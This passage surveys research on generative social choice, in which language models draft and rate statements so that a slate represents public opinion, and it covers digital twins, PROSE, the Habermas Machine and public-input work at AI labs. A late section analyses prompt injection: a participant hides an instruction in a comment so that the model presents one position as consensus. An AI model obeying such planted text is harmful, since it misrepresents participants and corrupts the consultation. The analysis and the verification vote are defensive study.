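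Models set up to answer as particular people, called "digital twins", have had mixed results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins predicted these people's answers to a general US survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers later. Kinzinger (2026) built twins from survey records and reached at best 78.8% accuracy on answers the model had not seen, with a correlation of 0.59 between predicted and actual answers.

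Two reports from September 2026 are less favourable. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Ratto likewise found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

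Errors that fall unevenly across groups are a more serious objection to generative social choice than low average accuracy. If the model misjudges one group more than others, the process can assign that group's members a statement they would reject, even though the predicted ratings look good. An average error of 0.93 points could hide such a difference between groups. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must study and counteract bias against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the method for important decisions.

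The high ratings from the second abortion sample do not resolve the dispute either. The slate from a single prompt did almost as well without predicting how individuals would rate statements, so a slate can suit the public even if nobody can predict what each person thinks. The 500 hidden ratings are more direct evidence of how accurate such predictions are.

The two pilots used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may predict ratings better, although Ratto's results suggest that they still predict poorly when given only a person's demographic group. A search found no repetitions of either pilot with models from 2025 or 2026.

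Most recent related work addresses other questions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) has models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 answer existing survey questions about inequality, not rate new statements. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate model-written statements. Chooi and colleagues used synthetic preferences to test their search for common ground.

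In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), 746 participants tried AI agents that deliberated on their behalf. They considered the agents useful and fair, and preferred them to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents instructed to write at greater length or to cooperate less had more influence.

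## Use in public consultation and in setting rules for AI

The first pilot of generative social choice grew out of OpenAI's attempt to consult the public about its models. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The program paid for part of the work by Fish and colleagues, whose pilot on chatbot personalization addressed a question OpenAI had posed.

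After the grants, OpenAI set out to design a process for collecting public input and using it to train its models. Its later work concerned the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reported surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide and comparing their views with the Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they did not. The survey tested rules that OpenAI had already written, whereas generative social choice starts from an open question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

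For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with the most support across opinion groups. It measured this support by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of people who agree in each group. With two groups, a rule that 90% of each group supports scores about 0.81. A rule that everyone in one group supports, but only 20% of the other, scores about 0.20 and has little chance of selection. By contrast, if the group that fully supports it made up 40% of the participants, a proportional slate of five rules would give that group two places.

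No laboratory, including OpenAI and Anthropic, is known to have used a proportional slate to write a model's rules or train a model.

### From a slate to a decision

A laboratory that had such a slate would still need to turn it into rules. The abortion slate shows which views exist and how common they are, but no law can follow all five of its statements, and BJR does not determine which should prevail. A vote would favour the majority, while negotiators might look for a compromise. A chatbot could describe every view or let each user pick one. The choice between these options may matter more to the losing side than the wording of its statement.

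Anthropic's selection rule avoids this difficulty by dropping contested rules, but this also keeps the public's views on the most divisive questions from influencing the model.

Boehmer and colleagues describe one setting, participatory budgeting, in which the slate would itself be the decision. Residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. Projects replace statements and costs replace word counts, so 10% of the residents control 10% of the budget, and the city can carry out every project on the slate. The theorems apply unchanged, but the queries are much harder to answer because a model would have to invent projects that residents want and that fit the budget. GPT-4o could not do this. Boehmer and colleagues intend the method in its present form to inform decisions at most.

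### PROSE and the Bowling Green comments

Public consultations often need a good summary even when somebody else will make the decision. Polis produces a report that highlights comments from the main camps, and governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used it for national policy. The United Nations has used Remesh, a similar platform, in peacebuilding. The questionnaires from the two pilots would be a burden in such settings, since the abortion survey took a median of 26 minutes.

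Boehmer and colleagues implemented their word-budget algorithm in a program called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a total length for the slate. They tried it on comments from a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They picked 41 participants by hand to ensure that some suggestions overlapped, and limited the slate to 164 words, four per person.

| Method | Mean rating (1 to 6) | Tested statements that broke BJR |
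|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.54 | 5% |
| One prompt containing all the comments | 3.06 | 13% |
| Clustering, with one statement per cluster | 2.79 | 37% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 2.76 | 22% |
| One prompt containing only the topic | 2.54 | 32% |

PROSE also did better for people whom the slates served poorly. Its 25th-percentile rating was 3, against about 2 for every other method. Its average rating of 3.54 is only about the middle of the scale, though the slates had just four words per person.

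GPT-4o rated these slates by predicting each person's ratings from their comments; no one in Bowling Green rated them directly. It used a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE was not graded on the same predictions it had optimized for. The two prompts' ratings had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent but also means that at least one of the prompts predicts people's opinions poorly.

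The test for violations favoured PROSE, because all 100 statements used in it came from PROSE's own run and so had been available to PROSE but not to the other methods. However, the two single-prompt slates were given the most favourable assignment of people to statements, while PROSE kept the assignment made during its run. Recomputing that assignment would typically have raised PROSE's average by about 15%.

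Boehmer and colleagues ran the same comparison on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity drug. PROSE had the highest average on all three. Across all four datasets, 14 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. The two exceptions were both on the obesity drug, where PROSE's lead over its own five-statement version (p = 0.224) and over the prompt with only the topic (p = 0.053) could be due to chance.

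The abortion pilot left open whether the method is more useful on local topics that a model knows little about, and these results help answer that. Adding the residents' comments to the single prompt raised its average from 2.54 to 3.06 in Bowling Green, while adding the reviews lowered it from 3.15 to 2.75 on the obesity drug, so what people wrote mattered more on the local topic. The algorithm itself did not contribute more there, since PROSE beat the prompt with all the comments by 0.48 points in Bowling Green and by 0.64 to 0.77 on the drug reviews.

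### Choosing among people's own comments

A consultation can also keep participants' own words and use BJR only to choose among them. This removes the risk that a model misstates a view, but limits the slate to what participants wrote. In February 2026, Hafid and colleagues compared several selection rules on six questions about protest from a Remesh dataset. One rule selects the comments with the most approvals, and a bridging rule ranks each comment by its approval in the political group that likes it least. A diversity rule selects comments meant to cover the whole range of opinion, and the remaining rules approximate JR, BJR and a new standard, DiverseBJR.

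DiverseBJR requires that a slate satisfy BJR and that replacing any selected comment with one that differs more clearly from the rest of the slate would break BJR. Hafid and colleagues do not prove that such a slate exists whenever a BJR slate does. Their program avoids near-copies of comments it has already chosen, as long as a quick check indicates that the remaining places can still be filled in a way that satisfies BJR.

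When only two or three comments could be chosen, DiverseBJR usually left the fewest people without a comment they approved of, and its selections contained little repetition. Picking the most approved comments did about as well as picking at random, or worse. Bridging was a good compromise, but it requires knowing every participant's political leaning. The evidence for DiverseBJR comes mainly from the two questions the researchers classed as controversial, which had 105 and 307 participants, although the findings also held on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. On the other four questions, most comments were so widely approved that almost any rule worked.

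### Systems that return something else

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, produces one statement for the whole group. A model writes candidate statements from the members' opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick a winner. Members can criticise the winning statement, and the model then revises it. Fish and colleagues note that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. A single statement is more useful than a slate when a group has to act together, but a slate better shows readers how opinion divides.

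*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses the Habermas Machine as a possible way to ease the conflict between broad participation, real discussion and political equality. Generative social choice does not help with discussion, because its participants never read one another's arguments and the slate reflects the opinions they already held.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness criterion as the statement is generated. A base model proposes likely next tokens. For each participant, a model prompted with that person's opinion then calculates the probability of the text so far. The search keeps the four partial texts that do best for the least satisfied participant and extends them until a statement is complete.

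On three topics, this search's statements scored 2.87 on a measure of how improbable a statement was under the worst-off participant's model, where lower is better, while the Habermas Machine's scored 15.69. But the search had optimized this measure, and the Habermas Machine's statements may have scored worse simply because a different model wrote them. People also might not prefer the statements that score better. When Blair and Larson compared this kind of probability with the ratings of 42 people in an abortion survey, the correlation was somewhat low.

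Blair and Larson also describe a lottery over statements that is proportional in a different sense from a slate. If 60% of a group values only one statement and 40% values only another, the lottery picks the majority's statement 60% of the time. This gives each side a fair chance, but readers see only the winning statement. They recommend using such outputs for discussion, not as binding decisions.

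Kraiczy and colleagues are developing a chatbot that answers questions by consulting simulated citizens. If a user asked whether their country should have mandatory military service, the chatbot would consult perhaps 10 of 1,000 simulated citizens and combine their views into a reply. Unlike a survey, it could cover any question at any time. So far, the researchers have worked out how to choose the ten and left the writing of the reply to later work. They tested the selection method on political questions and personal dilemmas, but measured only how well the ten represented the other simulations. Whether the ten represent real people depends on how closely each simulation matches the person it is based on.

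In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis and colleagues tested AI agents that produce a policy, in November 2026. Each agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents, while a separate model drafts and revises the text. In early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed on written policies as soon as they could, so the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities instead. The results for the 746 human participants therefore concern budgets rather than written policies.

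In a direct comparison at the end, those participants gave an average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, of 7.6 to taking part themselves, 6.9 to the agents and 6.1 to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. By these ratings, the agents closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person. Anthis and colleagues report a figure of 68%, which comes from a questionnaire after each process. Taking part in person meant joining a discussion with four AI agents. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other humans, which nobody had tried, participants split evenly between that and the agents.

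Other evidence suggests that many people would rather have AI help them make decisions than decide for them. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 49.7% of respondents chose an AI that helps them understand community issues but leaves the decision to them.

Agents can also lose what is particular about a person. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. A model that condenses participants' answers before writing a slate could lose individual differences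 in the same way.

In the November experiments, agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also moved the budget further towards their person's wishes, as did those told to write at length or cooperate less. The greedy process gives everyone equal weight, however long their comment is, but its predictions may be more accurate for people who write more. One risk of collecting more text is surveillance, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns becomes easier as representations of citizens become more detailed.

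### Manipulation and the confirming vote

If a slate can influence a law or a widely used chatbot, some participants will have a reason to cheat. A participant could hide an instruction to the model in their comment, for example to present one position as the consensus. In the discriminative query, the instruction mainly affects the predicted ratings of the person who wrote it, because the prompt contains only that person's answers. The generative query is more exposed because it combines many people's text. A hidden instruction could change the statement for a whole group. If the model copied the instruction into the statement, the instruction would also enter the prompts that predict everyone's ratings.

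The results can be biased even if nobody manipulates the process. A model may write weak statements for views it handles badly, and the algorithm cannot select a good statement that the model never wrote. People can inspect the algorithm's steps, but nobody can fully explain why the model produced a certain wording or predicted a certain rating. Blair and Larson object that a model given a broad instruction to be fair determines what counts as fair, and so takes over some of the organisers' power to set the agenda.

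Fish and colleagues respond with a "trust, but verify" rule for high-stakes uses. Participants vote on the finished slate alongside their own written statements. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a BJR violation. Otherwise, they can run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR from the statements people voted on. By this standard, the result is no worse than that of a process without AI, even if someone has completely corrupted the model's output.

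If 100 participants each contributed one statement and the slate had five, a full check would require everyone to rate 105 statements. With 1,000 participants, it would take more than a million ratings in total. In the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, the average participant voted on about 11 comments. Organisers could show each person a sample, but they would then have to estimate the missing votes and might miss a real violation.

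Checking a slate is easy when the assignment of people to statements is fixed. For every participant's statement and every rating level, the organisers count the people who rate that statement at or above that level and their own assigned statement below it. The slate passes if no count reaches a fair share. If one does, another assignment might still work, but searching for one is hard. Hafid and colleagues consider exact checks impractical for consultations with tens of thousands of votes.

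The vote can also miss a bad slate, because BJR covers every possible statement and the vote covers only those that participants wrote. If 20 people would agree on a statement that none of them thought of, the vote cannot show that the slate fails to represent them. The method uses a language model precisely to find such statements. Participants' own statements are also fairly weak alternatives, so a slanted slate could pass simply because nobody had written anything that 20 people liked better. In the abortion data, GPT-4o predicted that people would prefer a generated statement to one by a random member of their small group 74.5% of the time.

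Fifteen people out of 100 cannot block a slate that misrepresents them, because a valid complaint takes 20. Twenty people acting together can block almost any slate by giving top ratings to a statement of their own and the lowest rating to everything on the slate. The check does not detect insincere ratings or a single person controlling all 20 accounts. It also does not cover who chose the question, whom the organisers invited, or what they do with the slate once it has passed.
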